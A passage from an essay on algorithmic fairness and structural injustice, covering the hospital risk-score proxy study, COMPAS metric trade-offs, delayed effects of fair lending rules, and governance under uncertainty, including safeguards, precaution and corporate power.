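After Obermeyer and colleagues told the manufacturer of the hospital software about their findings, it repeated their analysis on its national data and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same risk scores. The researchers suggested changing only the target variable and keeping the same patients, inputs and training method. The new model predicted an index that combined cost with health, instead of future cost. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758 conditions. Neither model used patients' race.

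The researchers also used the hospital's data to train three models of their own that differed only in the outcome they predicted. The table describes the patients each model ranked in the top 3 per cent for risk. Avoidable costs are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Target variable | Black share of these patients | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
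|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

A developer could have defended any of these targets, and all three models predicted reasonably well. But the Black share of the highest-risk group was nearly twice as large with the last model as with the first.

Doctors did much less to correct the bias, although they could consider each patient individually. Of the patients in the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. That share would have been 18.3 per cent if the hospital had drawn the same number of patients at random from each band of risk scores, and 26.9 per cent if it had chosen those in each band with the most predicted chronic conditions. These simulations leave out administrative hurdles that also affected who enrolled, but they suggest that a better target can correct more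 of the bias than a well-informed person reviewing a bad score.

The 84 per cent figure describes a gap in the manufacturer's data. It is not evidence that any patient's health improved, because when the study appeared, the researchers were still working with the manufacturer on a better model and hoped the company would adopt the improvements later. The repair also did not address the $1,801 spending gap, which scoring software could not be expected to close.

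### What the repair team had to know

Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that biases of this kind "are fixable", but add that finding a new target takes "deep understanding of the domain". In their own study, the scores looked fair when checked against costs, so the researchers had to doubt that cost measured need before they could find the problem.

They also had to know what the programme was for. Care management mainly prevents sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital. It increases spending on some other kinds of care, such as visits to a family doctor, and doesn't reduce costs overall. This is a reason to predict avoidable costs or illness rather than total spending. Hospitals also assume that the sickest patients benefit most from the extra attention, and comparing risk scores can't test that assumption.

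Even the count of chronic conditions may be biased, because a condition usually enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. Black patients in the sample had more recorded conditions on average than White patients (1.90 against 1.20) but fewer outpatient visits (4.31 against 4.94), so some of their illnesses may have gone undiagnosed. If so, the repaired model still understates their need, and a test that relies on recorded conditions can't measure by how much. Obermeyer and colleagues also compared laboratory results and blood pressure. These are a better check, but patients still have to see a clinician to have them measured.

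The problem is worse when the outcome is a human judgement. A model that learns from a firm's past hiring decisions will also learn the managers' prejudices. If the firm then checks the model against the same decisions, the model will look accurate.

### Which errors and which groups

A team that has chosen a good outcome must still decide which errors to equalise. Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, recounts the dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined its use in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had labelled Black people high risk about twice as often as white people. The software's defenders replied that each score meant the same for both groups, since Black and white defendants with the same score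 reoffended at about the same rate.

Both sides can be right, as an invented example with two groups of defendants shows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Labelled high risk | 60 | 20 |
| High-risk defendants later arrested | 36 | 12 |
| Labelled low risk | 40 | 80 |
| Low-risk defendants later arrested | 4 | 8 |
| High-risk labels among those not arrested | 24 of 60 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

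In both groups, police later arrest 60 per cent of the people labelled high risk and 10 per cent of those labelled low risk. Yet people who are not arrested are four times as likely to have been labelled high risk in group A as in group B. This difference follows arithmetically from the arrest totals, which are 40 members of A and 20 of B. When overall arrest rates differ, no imperfect tool can give its labels the same meaning in both groups and also produce equal rates of false positives and false negatives across them. *Beyond "Fairness"* (Madaio, Mayfield and colleagues, 2021) describes the choice between metrics as ultimately social and political.

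The choice should also depend on why the rates differ. If police watch group A more closely and so arrest its members more often for the same conduct, some predictions about A will count as correct only because of the extra policing. Neither metric would reveal this, because both are calculated as if arrest records accurately showed who had offended.

Somebody must also decide which groups to compare. Suppose a lender approves 40 of 100 Black women, 60 of 100 Black men, 60 of 100 white women and 40 of 100 white men. The approval rate is 50 per cent for each race and for each sex. The lower rates for Black women and white men show up only when race and sex are considered together. A team can't check every combination of traits, since ten yes-or-no traits make 1,024 combinations, many with too few people for a reliable comparison, so it has to guess where problems are likely. Madaio and colleagues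 mention a study that looked at race and gender together and found that facial recognition systems performed particularly poorly on Black women.

Comparisons like these need data on race, sex or disability, and Madaio and colleagues warn that collecting it can threaten the privacy of groups that institutions have long watched most closely. The data may also leave out the people most affected. Everyone in the hospital study had insurance, so its figures don't cover uninsured patients.

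### When equal approval rates lower credit scores

A bank that lends to two groups at the same rate appears fair on the day it makes the loans. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked what would happen to the borrowers' credit scores afterwards. In their simulations, a borrower who repays gains 75 points and one who defaults loses 150. If a borrower repays with probability p, the expected change is:

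75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

This is zero when p is two thirds. Below that, loans lower scores on average.

The bank has a break-even point too. Suppose a default costs it four times what it earns from a repaid loan. Its expected profit is then proportional to p − 4(1 − p), or 5p − 4, so it expects to make money only on borrowers who are more than 80 per cent likely to repay. Borrowers whose chance of repaying is between 67 and 80 per cent would benefit from loans that the bank prefers to refuse. A rule that pushes the bank to lend to this group helps them, but if it also pushes the bank to lend to people well below 67 per cent, it harms those additional borrowers.

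A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Group A has 100 applicants, and one unit of profit is what the bank earns from one repaid loan.

| Chance of repaying | Members of A | Average change in score per loan | Average profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | +52.5 | +0.5 |
| 70% | 20 | +7.5 | −0.5 |
| 50% | 60 | −37.5 | −1.5 |

Group B has 400 applicants, of whom 320 have a 90 per cent chance of repaying and 80 have a 50 per cent chance. Without any rule, the bank lends to 20 per cent of A and 80 per cent of B, and A's average score rises by 10.5 points. If it lent to 40 members of A, the rise would be 12 points. But a rule requiring equal approval rates, which computer scientists call demographic parity, lets the bank choose the rate. The bank earns the most by approving 80 per cent of both groups, because its profits on the larger group outweigh its losses on the smaller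 one. Although the rule favours A, A's average score then falls by 3 points.

Liu and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation based on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. Equal approval rates lowered the average score of Black people when a default cost the bank four times its profit on a repaid loan, but not when it cost ten times the profit, because the bank then lent more cautiously.

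They also tested a metric called equal opportunity, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, had proposed. It requires equal approval rates only among people who would repay:

P(approved | would repay, group A) = P(approved | would repay, group B)

This rule didn't lower Black people's average score in either simulation, but Liu and colleagues prove that it can do so in other circumstances. A regulator therefore can't tell from approval rates alone which rule is safe, because that depends on how likely people are to repay, what a default costs the bank and how it affects the borrower.

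Liu and colleagues chose the 75 and 150 points for a simple model, so the two-thirds threshold is an illustration, not a guide to actual lending. The model also assumes that a refusal leaves an applicant's score unchanged. This assumption is nearly true of credit scores, but someone in Sandy's position who can't borrow for a deposit may lose her home. If a bank underestimates how often a group repays, extra lending to that group is less likely to do harm. A regulator who wanted to apply the result would need to know whether the bank's scores contain this error, which may well have structural causes.

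Liu and colleagues suggest that a bank could instead raise the disadvantaged group's average score as much as possible while limiting the profit it gives up. In the invented example, the bank would stop at 40 loans to group A and lose about 6 per cent of its profit. But the bank would have to predict how loans would affect people who don't currently get them.

### Models of what a decision does

Most prediction software can't provide that knowledge. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a firm whose hostility to women makes them less productive. Software trained on the firm's records may correctly predict that the next woman will do worse than a man, but it can't predict how she would do if the firm stopped being hostile.

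Some researchers therefore model the consequences of decisions directly. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) proposes a method for training a model to be as accurate as possible while keeping its later effects on people within fixed limits. The method requires a measure of what happened to each person after an earlier decision. Liu and colleagues note that such approaches have an advantage over causal diagrams that try to trace the effects of race, because a lender has to learn only how a loan changes a borrower's prospects. That is a more tangible question than what would be different if the borrower were white.

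A model of consequences can also lower the estimated cost of fairness. A loan at the bank's break-even point costs it nothing on average, and a borrower who repays returns as a better customer. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) use this in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* to prove that a lender that gives some weight to fairness can end up with both higher profits and a fairer result than one that gives it none. The proof is simplest when fairness means improving the position of the worse-off group. If fairness means equality, the lender can also comply by refusing more people in the better-off group, and the benefit must then outweigh what it loses by refusing them. With Liu and colleagues' numbers, a borrower with an 80 per cent chance of repaying, the bank's break-even point, gains 30 points on average, so the first few extra loans benefit both sides.

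Valdrighi and colleagues also found that some measures improve when people become worse off. If a lender measures how accurately it sorts good risks from bad, its accuracy can rise when borrowers default, because their credit scores fall and they become easier to recognise as bad risks. A metric that counts wrongly refused applicants can also improve when refusals do harm, because people whom a refusal makes much less able to repay no longer count as wrongly refused. A team that watched only these figures could report progress while its decisions were damaging people's credit.

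Another possibility is to leave the algorithm alone and change what follows from its decisions. Zhang and Hosoi (2024), in *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality*, model this with mortgages. After a payment on time, a borrower's chance of repaying rises by an amount k. After a late payment, it falls by c times k, so c measures how severe the penalty is. The expected change for an approved borrower is:

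k[p − c(1 − p)]

This is positive only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). With Liu and colleagues' numbers, c is 2, which gives the same threshold of two thirds.

Zhang and Hosoi prove that if the advantaged group has better chances of repaying at every level, and nobody's chance reaches 0 or 100 per cent, no single approval threshold for everyone will narrow the gap between the groups' averages. Lowering c can do more. If a default took 75 points off a borrower's score instead of 150 in the invented example, approving 80 per cent of group A would raise its average score by 18 points instead of lowering it by 3, with the bank making the same loans. A government could try to lower c by softening the effect of one late payment on credit scores, or by letting borrowers pause their payments in a crisis. Zhang and Hosoi cite evidence that such pauses reduced inequality during the Covid-19 pandemic.

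Their simulations compare changing the threshold, lowering the penalty for everyone, and lowering it only for the disadvantaged group. A policymaker who cared mostly about equality often did best by changing the threshold, since this could close the gap by making the advantaged group worse off. One who cared more about total gains more often did best by lowering the penalty only for the disadvantaged group. So even with a correct model, policymakers have to decide how much equality matters before they can choose a policy.

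These results rest on strong assumptions. In the mortgage model, k stays fixed, refusal changes nothing, the lender reassesses everyone at each step, and no outside event affects anyone. To apply the model to Massachusetts, Zhang and Hosoi predicted late payments from a few loan features. Their data probably understated the racial gap because they covered only mortgage applicants, and many people who can't afford a home never apply.

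The model also leaves out houses and their prices. If easier credit brings more buyers to a town that builds few homes, prices will rise, and some of the benefit will go to people who already own property. A modeller could add prices, but would then have to estimate how they respond to lending and building. Social scientists struggle with questions like this one, so the difficulty remains in the model's assumptions. But the model makes those assumptions explicit, so a critic can change a number and see whether the conclusion still holds.

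### What fairness metrics leave out

Kasirzadeh thinks choosing a better outcome to measure would not be enough to fix fairness metrics, because most of them treat justice as a matter of distribution, such as who gets the loans or who suffers the errors. Young was concerned with the processes that put people in a weak position to begin with, and these processes can continue even when a system satisfies the metric.

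Kasirzadeh gives the example of Mandy, a low-paid single mother of two in a city where a large technology company has driven up the cost of housing. Her landlord evicts her to renovate and charge more. Under public pressure, the company offers cheap loans through software that satisfies an equality of opportunity metric, and announces that it has put social justice into practice. Mandy receives the maximum amount, but she still can't keep up with the cost of living there and will probably sink into debt.

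Better measurement would help detect the harm in this story. Equal opportunity concerns applicants who would repay, so it isn't suited to detecting harm to someone who can't repay. A team that followed borrowers for two years would find that people like Mandy had ended up worse off, but this would not show the team the role of rents. Everyone in the city faces the same housing market, with or without a loan, so comparing borrowers with non-borrowers can't show what the market does to both. The team would have to compare the city with others, and it would do so only if it already suspected that housing was the problem.

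Madaio and colleagues make a similar argument about AI in schools. Researchers have checked whether software that predicts which students will drop out is equally accurate for male and female students, and whether software that detects boredom or confusion works as well in rural schools as in urban ones. In doing so, they have taken for granted that the software is worth having. Madaio and colleagues see a precedent in the history of standardised tests. Older American tests included questions about polo and regattas, and test-makers learned to find unfair questions by comparing groups' results. They paid less attention to how they defined ability, or to whom a test might harm even when it worked as intended.

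Suppose a school moves every student with a high predicted risk of dropping out into easier courses. If those courses lead nowhere, equally accurate predictions only mean that the school identifies at-risk students equally well in each group and then holds them back. The example supports the critics' point about what equal accuracy can prove. But somebody would have to follow the students to find out whether easier courses do hold them back.

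### Harms that theory missed

Critics of measurement often depend on examples of harm that people discovered by counting. For example, Madaio and colleagues cite the hospital study as evidence that AI can reproduce bias, and Kasirzadeh draws on ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS.

The hospital study is an especially good argument against putting theory first. The relevant knowledge about spending was two decades old, but hospitals were still using the product when Obermeyer and colleagues compared its scores with patients' health. Nobody could have worked out from theory how much sicker Black patients at the cut-off would be, or that a new target would remove most of the excess illness.

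Theory can also wrongly predict a system's effects, as it did for one of the predictive policing systems in the Baltimore simulation. It can likewise be wrong to assume that equal approval rates must help the group that gets fewer loans. In both cases, someone with a fairly crude measure of the results would have found the error.

The case for measurement is strongest when a team can test a system before using it. Obermeyer and colleagues worked from old records, so a hospital with similar records could run their test before it bought the software.

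Records help much less when a system will treat people in a way nobody has before. A bank doesn't know what loans would do to applicants it has always refused, and a firm that has never hired women has no record of how they perform there. Sometimes an organisation can find out cheaply, for example by lending to a few applicants just below its usual threshold and following them for two years. But Valdrighi and colleagues point out that such experiments can be ethically troubling, giving the example of a court that decides on bail by tossing a coin. A court that won't do that has to rely on someone's account of how the people it has always jailed would behave if released.

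## The view that governance should assume the knowledge will be missing

A city that plans to rank housing applicants by software can consult sociologists, talk to tenants and test the software on old records, and still be wrong about what will happen once landlords and caseworkers adjust to it. Some writers conclude that governments should plan for this ignorance by deciding beforehand who will watch for harm and who can stop a system that causes it.

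### Too early to know, too late to change

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the problem its best-known form in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can easily change it but don't know enough about its harms to say what to change. By the time they can see the harms, change has become "costly and slow". Croy (1996) recounts one of Collingridge's examples, the car, in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908, changing the design and use of cars was easy, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. Decades later the pollution was obvious, but so many other things depended on cars that change was hard.

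Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would help and advised people to prefer technologies whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list the warning signs he looked for: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. A formula that ranks one city's housing applicants has few of these features. A general-purpose model trained in huge data centres has several, so a city can usually correct its own formula more easily than a model it rents.

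The hospital software fits the dilemma only loosely. Researchers already knew the relevant fact about spending, and changing the software's target variable could still remove most of the bias after hospitals had adopted it.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a review of environmental and safety regulation by the law professor Edward Parson, finds that regulators have often coped well with new technologies that cause harm in familiar ways, such as an industrial process that emits a known pollutant. They have struggled when the harm depends on how people respond. For example, people with more efficient cars drive more, which can undo up to a third of the fuel saving.

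Structural injustice mostly belongs with the harder cases, since it arises from many people responding to rules and to one another. But a bad proxy is a more familiar kind of problem, and an inspector who has seen one before can look for it even in entirely new software.

Parson also counts civil aviation and nuclear power as successes, although nobody can fully model how their accidents will happen. Operators add several layers of protection and learn from small failures. This approach suits industries in which technically competent organisations run the equipment and almost everyone agrees that disasters must not happen. Landlords and welfare offices are far more numerous and varied than airlines and nuclear operators, and people often disagree about whether refusing a particular applicant was wrong. A plane crash is also obvious, whereas a hospital may have no record that it overlooked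 a sick patient.

### Institutions that look for what experts overlook

In *Technologies of Humility*, Jasanoff (2003) argues that governments need regular ways of dealing with what they don't know. By "technologies" she means methods, or "institutionalized habits of thought", for facing the unknown, the uncertain, the ambiguous and the uncontrollable. She contrasts them with the usual practice of having experts calculate risks, costs and benefits for officials. In her view, officials should also ask what a technology is for and who will suffer if it fails.

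She proposes four things to examine, which she calls framing, vulnerability, distribution and learning. A hospital buying the care-management software could have used them to ask the following questions:

- Framing: are we looking for sick patients or expensive ones?
- Vulnerability: which patients would suffer most if the software missed them?
- Distribution: who will get the places, and who will lose them?
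- Learning: how would we find out that we had been wrong, and what would we do then?

Nobody needs a theory of racial gaps in medical spending to ask these four questions, and asking the first might have been enough to expose the proxy. But a hurried committee could answer them in a few lines and learn nothing, so Jasanoff wants citizens to bring their own knowledge to such decisions. Her proposal overlaps with standpoint theory, though it doesn't depend on the claim that disadvantaged people know best. She has also written that policy has to rest on prudence and concern for the vulnerable where science falls short.

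Fifteen years after her article, Genus and Stirling found that the movement for "responsible innovation" in research policy had not put her principles into practice effectively. They also criticised Collingridge for never explaining how to identify the people a technology will affect, or how those people could influence decisions against more powerful interests. Even an institution that plans for surprises therefore needs a way to decide whom to listen to when they happen.

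### From ignorance to obligation

In *The Priority of the Epistemic*, Scott Scheall and Parker Crutchfield (2021) ask how ignorance affects people's duties. Scheall's work draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no central planner could gather all the knowledge scattered through a society. Scheall and Crutchfield's argument, summarized roughly below, starts from "ought implies can", a principle that most philosophers accept in some form.

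1. If someone ought to do something, she can do it.
2. "Can" must mean that she can do it deliberately, and not just by luck.
3. To be able to do something deliberately is to know enough, or be able to learn enough, to bring it about without luck.
4. So if someone doesn't know enough to do something, and can't learn enough, she has no duty to do it.

The second step is crucial. If "can" included luck, the principle would rule out almost no duties, because with enough luck a person can do almost anything. It would also be useless as a guide, because people can't tell in advance when they will be lucky. Mere physical possibility is no better as a test, because it would make many absurd things potential duties.

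Scheall and Crutchfield (2025) add, in *The misplaced, if not erroneous, nature of many obligation attributions*, that someone with part of the necessary knowledge has a duty only as far as that knowledge goes. For example, it may make sense to tell an ordinary person that she should contribute what she can to world peace, but it makes little sense to tell her that she must secure it.

Suppose a manager at the company behind the hospital software tells an engineer to prevent structural injustice. If nobody knows enough to close even the gap in medical spending, then on Scheall and Crutchfield's account the engineer has no duty to prevent structural injustice. But if she has patients' health records, she can check whether equally ill patients get equal scores. She can also tell hospitals that the score predicts spending. The argument is useful because it gives the manager a reason to replace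 an impossible order with tasks that somebody can do.

The third step is too demanding if read strictly. Suppose a drug cures seven patients in ten. A doctor needs some luck to cure any particular patient, but she still ought to prescribe the drug. Scheall and Crutchfield could fairly reply that her duty is to prescribe, not to cure. But that reply also limits the excuse, because an engineer who knows of a change that would probably help can't refuse to make it merely because she can't guarantee a fair result.

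Scheall and Crutchfield also cite their own experiments, in which people were less willing to assign duties to decision-makers they knew to be ignorant. This suggests that the argument matches ordinary moral judgement, which could be wrong.

A duty that officials cannot fulfil can also do harm. Scheall argues that, other things being equal, policymakers pursue the goals they know how to reach, sometimes while pretending to pursue the ones the public wants. An agency told to end injustice in housing might settle for equal approval rates because its staff know how to calculate them. Scheall reasons from assumptions and offers no data on how often policymakers substitute goals in this way.

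### Finding out and holding back

Scheall and Crutchfield argue that people ought to have known only what they could deliberately have learned. This is their reply to the objection that the engineer ought to have known. They discuss an example from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, in which a social worker has more than 150 cases and a foster child in her care dies. Goldberg thinks she should have known that the child was in danger. Scheall and Crutchfield disagree, because with so many cases she could have found out only by luck. They say that if anyone failed in a duty, it was the government that employed her, provided its officials could have organised the service differently.

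The makers of the hospital software fare much worse under the same test. Researchers had already published the finding about spending, and because the company sold to hospitals, it could have asked one for health records to check against its scores. So the developers could have learned what they needed if something had prompted them to look.

That condition creates a loophole. Scheall and Crutchfield accept that people who are unaware of their own ignorance, and can't deliberately correct it, have no duty to act as if they knew better. They are discussing people who assign duties to others, but the point seems to apply equally to engineers. A company could then benefit from never asking awkward questions. A regulator could largely close the loophole by sending every developer and buyer a list of proxies that have failed before, so that they would know what to check.

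Refraining from an action often takes less knowledge than preventing harm. As Scheall and Crutchfield point out, someone who can't secure world peace may still have a duty not to promote conflict, and she can fulfil it by making coffee or going to the gym instead. An engineer who can't predict what a system will do can similarly decline to release it.

But ignorance alone doesn't create a duty to hold back. Scheall and Crutchfield say that when someone can't do something, she no longer has a duty to do it, but she doesn't gain a duty to avoid it. The case for holding back needs another premise, for example that the harm could be grave and hard to undo.

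Withholding a system can also leave people worse off. If a hospital rejects the software, its doctors must choose patients by their own judgement, and the doctors in the hospital study did little to correct the bias in the scores. To show that withholding a system is safer, someone has to find out how the existing process treats people.

### Responsibility without blame

Young thought people could be responsible for structural injustice without being at fault. Lin and Chen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, explain that people ordinarily deserve blame for a result only if they had enough control over it and knew what they were doing. People usually meet neither condition when thousands of them contribute to a result through everyday habits. Young kept blame for individual wrongs and added a forward-looking responsibility shared by everyone whose actions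 help keep an unjust structure going. A landlord who asks for the usual three months' deposit shares this responsibility for what happens to Sandy, as does someone who buys a renovated flat in the city centre. Neither can change the housing market alone, so they have to act with others.

Lin and Chen extend this responsibility from engineers to company heads, officials and ordinary people, including those who merely use AI services or leave the decisions to others. What each person should do depends on her position. Young suggests considering a person's power, how much she benefits from the structure, her interest in changing it, and whether she belongs to a group that can act together.

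An example from Lin and Chen shows why position matters. In the United States, cystic fibrosis mostly affects White people and sickle cell anaemia mostly affects Black people. The two diseases are about equally severe, but cystic fibrosis receives 3.4 times as much research funding per affected person. An engineer who joins a cystic fibrosis project can't do much about this gap, but the organisations that fund research can.

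Young's account avoids part of the argument from ignorance, because people can have this responsibility even if they didn't know they were contributing to an injustice. They still have to work out what to do about it. A well-meant campaign for equal approval rates could lower the credit scores of the people it was supposed to help, as in Liu and colleagues' simulations. In practice Young, much like Scheall and Crutchfield, asks people to contribute what they can with what they know.

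But Young also gives people a reason to combine their knowledge. A tenant, a caseworker and a programmer may together be able to trace a harm that none could trace alone. Scheall and Crutchfield mostly discuss single decision-makers, but an engineer who can't learn something herself may work for a company that can.

Critics complain that Young's account is too vague about what shared responsibility requires. If everyone is responsible, each person can wait for the others to act. Lin and Chen respond with recommendations for each stage of development, from choosing a problem to evaluating the system after release. Some of these, such as checking whether a system will serve the population it was designed for, suit developers who know little about structural injustice. Others assume developers have that knowledge, such as the advice to make sure that their data contain no biases against marginalised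 groups, which few developers would know how to do.

### What each safeguard requires people to know

Safeguards reduce the need for foresight, but each still depends on somebody knowing something at the right time.

| Safeguard | What somebody has to know | When |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Which early results would be a reason to stop | Before each expansion |
| Monitoring | What happened to the people the system judged, including those it rejected | For as long as the system is in use |
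| Right to contest | That a system influenced the decision, and on what grounds | Soon after the decision |
| Reversibility | What going back would cost and how likely it is | Before the old process disappears |
| Burden of proof on developers | What would count as good enough evidence | Before release |
| Refusal | That a whole type of use tends to fail or do serious harm | Before anyone builds or buys the system |

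In a staged release, a city might at first use its housing score for one applicant in twenty. This would probably expose a crude mistake, such as a score that rates people with no credit history as bad payers. The city would learn much less about structural effects, which may appear only when every landlord has adopted a score. It therefore has to keep watching for them after the full release, when Collingridge would expect change to be hardest.

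Monitoring needs data that organisations often don't collect. A bank knows whether its borrowers repaid, but not what became of the people it turned away. It also helps to have monitors who don't depend on the original experts. Genus and Stirling mention the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. A vendor that evaluates its own product could likewise repeat its original mistake.

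When people have a right to contest a decision, officials need to know less in advance, because the person affected supplies the missing facts. Sandy could tell a landlord that a score had counted somebody else's debt as hers, but only if she knew that the score existed and what had gone into it. Her appeal would also correct only her own case, unless somebody compared appeals to look for a pattern.

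Croy objects that reversibility, the seemingly natural answer to ignorance, costs money and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without making predictions. Suppose a city can keep its old manual process running for another year for £200,000, and that rebuilding it would cost £2 million. Leaving aside harm to applicants, keeping it is worthwhile only if the chance of needing it is above 10 per cent. Collingridge thought that people could judge how flexible a system was without predicting how it would interact with the world. Croy replies that they still wouldn't know whether the flexibility was worth its price.

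The objection is sound, but the city doesn't need a precise forecast. It only has to judge whether the chance is above or below 10 per cent, and other cities' experience with similar software may be enough for that. Croy himself recommends keeping some easily corrected options among those under development. A more serious limitation is that switching off a system, which may take only an afternoon, doesn't always reverse its effects. For example, the city can't give a family back a flat that somebody else now rents.

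A regulator can also require developers to provide evidence before release. Lin and Chen describe an automated test for diabetic eye disease that the US Food and Drug Administration authorised in 2018 after a successful trial. This approach makes developers, who have the most data, responsible for the proof, but the regulator has to know what evidence to ask for. It could reasonably require proof that equally ill patients get equal scores. If it demanded proof that a product would never add to structural injustice, nobody could comply, so the rule would amount to a ban.

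Some writers do want bans on certain uses. Lin and Chen allow that justice may require people not to develop or use AI at all in some areas. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan object more specifically to basing decisions about individuals on software's predictions of their future, as courts do when they use scores for defendants awaiting trial. They examined eight applications and concluded that the same criticisms applied to all eight and that redesigning the software would not easily resolve those criticisms. They would make developers show that such a tool is not harmful before anyone uses it.

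The poor results of the Fragile Families Challenge support their doubts about prediction. An official can act on such doubts without understanding any particular family or neighbourhood. Collingridge's approach similarly lets people learn from a whole class of past decisions when they know little about the new one. But a rule for a whole class will be wrong about some of its members.

Developers can make all of these safeguards work better by stating what their systems can't do. Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, calls for "humble technical practices", meaning quantitative or technical work that makes clear the limits of the knowledge it produces. In addition to the usual list of technical flaws at the end of a paper, he wants developers to say what numbers can't capture about a problem and direct readers to people who know about it from experience.

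A humble statement about the hospital software might have said that the score predicted spending, that nobody had compared it with patients' health, and that patients who struggled to reach a doctor might look healthier than they were. Making the first two points requires no knowledge of sociology, and the second would have given any hospital a reason to make the comparison. Scheall and Crutchfield offer another argument for such statements, which is that experts are usually better placed than anyone else to know the limits of their expertise.

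Widder bases his proposal on interviews with 75 people who work on technology. Many said it was a chore to complete the ethics forms required before releasing a system, such as model cards, which are short descriptions of a model and its performance. A statement of limits could become another such chore. It would be more useful if buyers could refuse a product because of the limits listed in the statement.

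### What caution costs

Precaution can keep a bad system in place. If a regulator had required two years of trials before the hospital software could change its target variable, the biased version would have kept choosing patients during the trials. A rule that applies only to new systems also does not require changes to existing ones or to untested human habits. Parson expects governments will sometimes have to impose stricter controls than they would if they knew more. He wants regulators to be able to loosen or tighten controls as they learn more.

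Parson would also give technically expert bodies more authority, and he admits that this would take some power away from democratic institutions. Jasanoff's proposals would instead involve citizens more. The difference matters because disadvantaged people often have the most to lose both from a harmful system and from the delay of a good one. They may not make the same trade-off as a committee of experts.

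Research on knee pain is an example of what a broad refusal to use AI could prevent. Black patients and poorer patients report more pain from osteoarthritis than doctors' standard assessments of their X-rays can explain. According to Lin and Chen, Emma Pierson and colleagues suspected that the assessments were biased because they rested on guidelines developed decades earlier, mostly from White British patients. The team trained a model to predict patients' own reports of pain from X-rays, and it explained much more of the difference than the standard assessments did. Some of the physical causes had been visible in the X-rays. No one has yet shown that the model improves treatment, but a ban on AI in diagnosis would have ruled out the research.

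A ban on predicting what defendants will do would have a similar drawback if Kleinberg and colleagues are right that an algorithm could in principle let New York jail far fewer people without increasing crime. Whether to refuse such tools or test them under strict conditions therefore depends partly on how badly judges decide without them.

Caution can also fail because many people don't report the harm. Suppose an office serves two groups of the same size and wrongly refuses 100 people in group A and 200 in group B. Of those refused, 40 per cent appeal in group A but only 10 per cent in group B, perhaps because people in group B have less free time or expect a hostile hearing. The office corrects every case it hears about.

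| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused | 100 | 200 |
| Appeal and succeed | 40 | 20 |
| Still wrongly refused | 60 | 180 |

An official who counted appeals would conclude that the office made twice as many mistakes about group A as about group B, when the reverse was true. The appeals would also widen the relative gap, leaving group B with three times as many uncorrected mistakes as group A.

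The office could avoid this error by having staff review a random sample of refusals from each group, whether or not anyone had complained. Staff would need enough information to recognise a wrong refusal, but they wouldn't need to know why members of group B so rarely appeal. The review would still miss people who never applied because they had heard the office turned people like them away. To find them, the office would have to look outside its records, for example by asking at homeless shelters.

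## Whether engineers lack the knowledge or the reason and power to use it

An office that reviews a random sample of its refusals may discover that it wrongly refuses people in group B more often than people in group A, and still do nothing. Reopening old cases costs money. The staff who did the review may have no authority to change the rules, and the manager who does may answer to someone who wants fewer approvals.

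Himmelreich and Lim worry that the people who build and run algorithmic systems don't understand structural injustice. A rival explanation is that many of these people understand enough, or could easily find out, but their employers reward other things, give them little say, or make money from the systems as they are. The disagreement affects what governments and companies should spend money on, because courses, advisers and consultation all supply knowledge. If engineers already have enough of it, these measures won't change what they build.

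### The case from power

McKeown (2024) argues in *With Power Comes Responsibility* that power plays a different part in pure, avoidable and deliberate structural injustice, and that responsibility therefore differs too. *The Benchmark Trap* recounts her example of deliberate structural injustice, in which multinational companies lobby governments to keep garment workers' pay low and threaten to take their business elsewhere.

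Knowledge probably helps less the more an injustice depends on power. People who contribute to a pure injustice can't see the combined effect of their actions, so showing them the pattern might persuade them to act differently. When an injustice is avoidable, somebody already has the means to reduce it, and explaining it to an engineer three levels below that person won't help much. The companies behind a deliberate injustice may understand it better than anyone, as when a clothing firm keeps a country's wages low by threatening to leave.

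*The Benchmark Trap* applies McKeown's types of structural injustice to benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare AI models. The questions in several popular benchmarks are disproportionately about men and Western places, so a lab that pays for training data about other regions gets little credit in the rankings. Researchers have complained about flaws in benchmarks for years. One review of 445 benchmarks for language models found that more than half used a contested definition of what they measured, or none at all. Labs still compete for high scores, which bring customers, citations and trust. *The Benchmark Trap* calls the resulting injustice avoidable because most people involved mean well and the big technology companies have enough influence to change how the field tests its models.

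This is an example of people knowing about a problem and carrying on regardless. But they also lack knowledge, because according to the article the field has no better alternative to benchmarks. A single lab that gave up the popular tests would lose an easy way to compare its models with its competitors', so labs may have the power to change the practice only if they act together.

Balch (2024), in *Why Algorithms Remain Unjust*, puts the blame on ownership. The argument runs roughly as follows.

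1. A few large technology companies own the most powerful hardware, can hire the best people and can buy any smaller rival.
2. So they largely decide which algorithms get built, and what for.
3. They care about a just society only as far as it earns them more than the present one.
4. Making an algorithm fairer leaves those decisions in the same hands.
5. So reforming algorithms will not, by itself, end the injustice.

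Balch thinks even free software is less of an exception than it looks. Meta and Google maintain or fund PyTorch and TensorFlow, two of the main machine learning libraries, and anyone who wants to train a large model still has to buy or rent the hardware.

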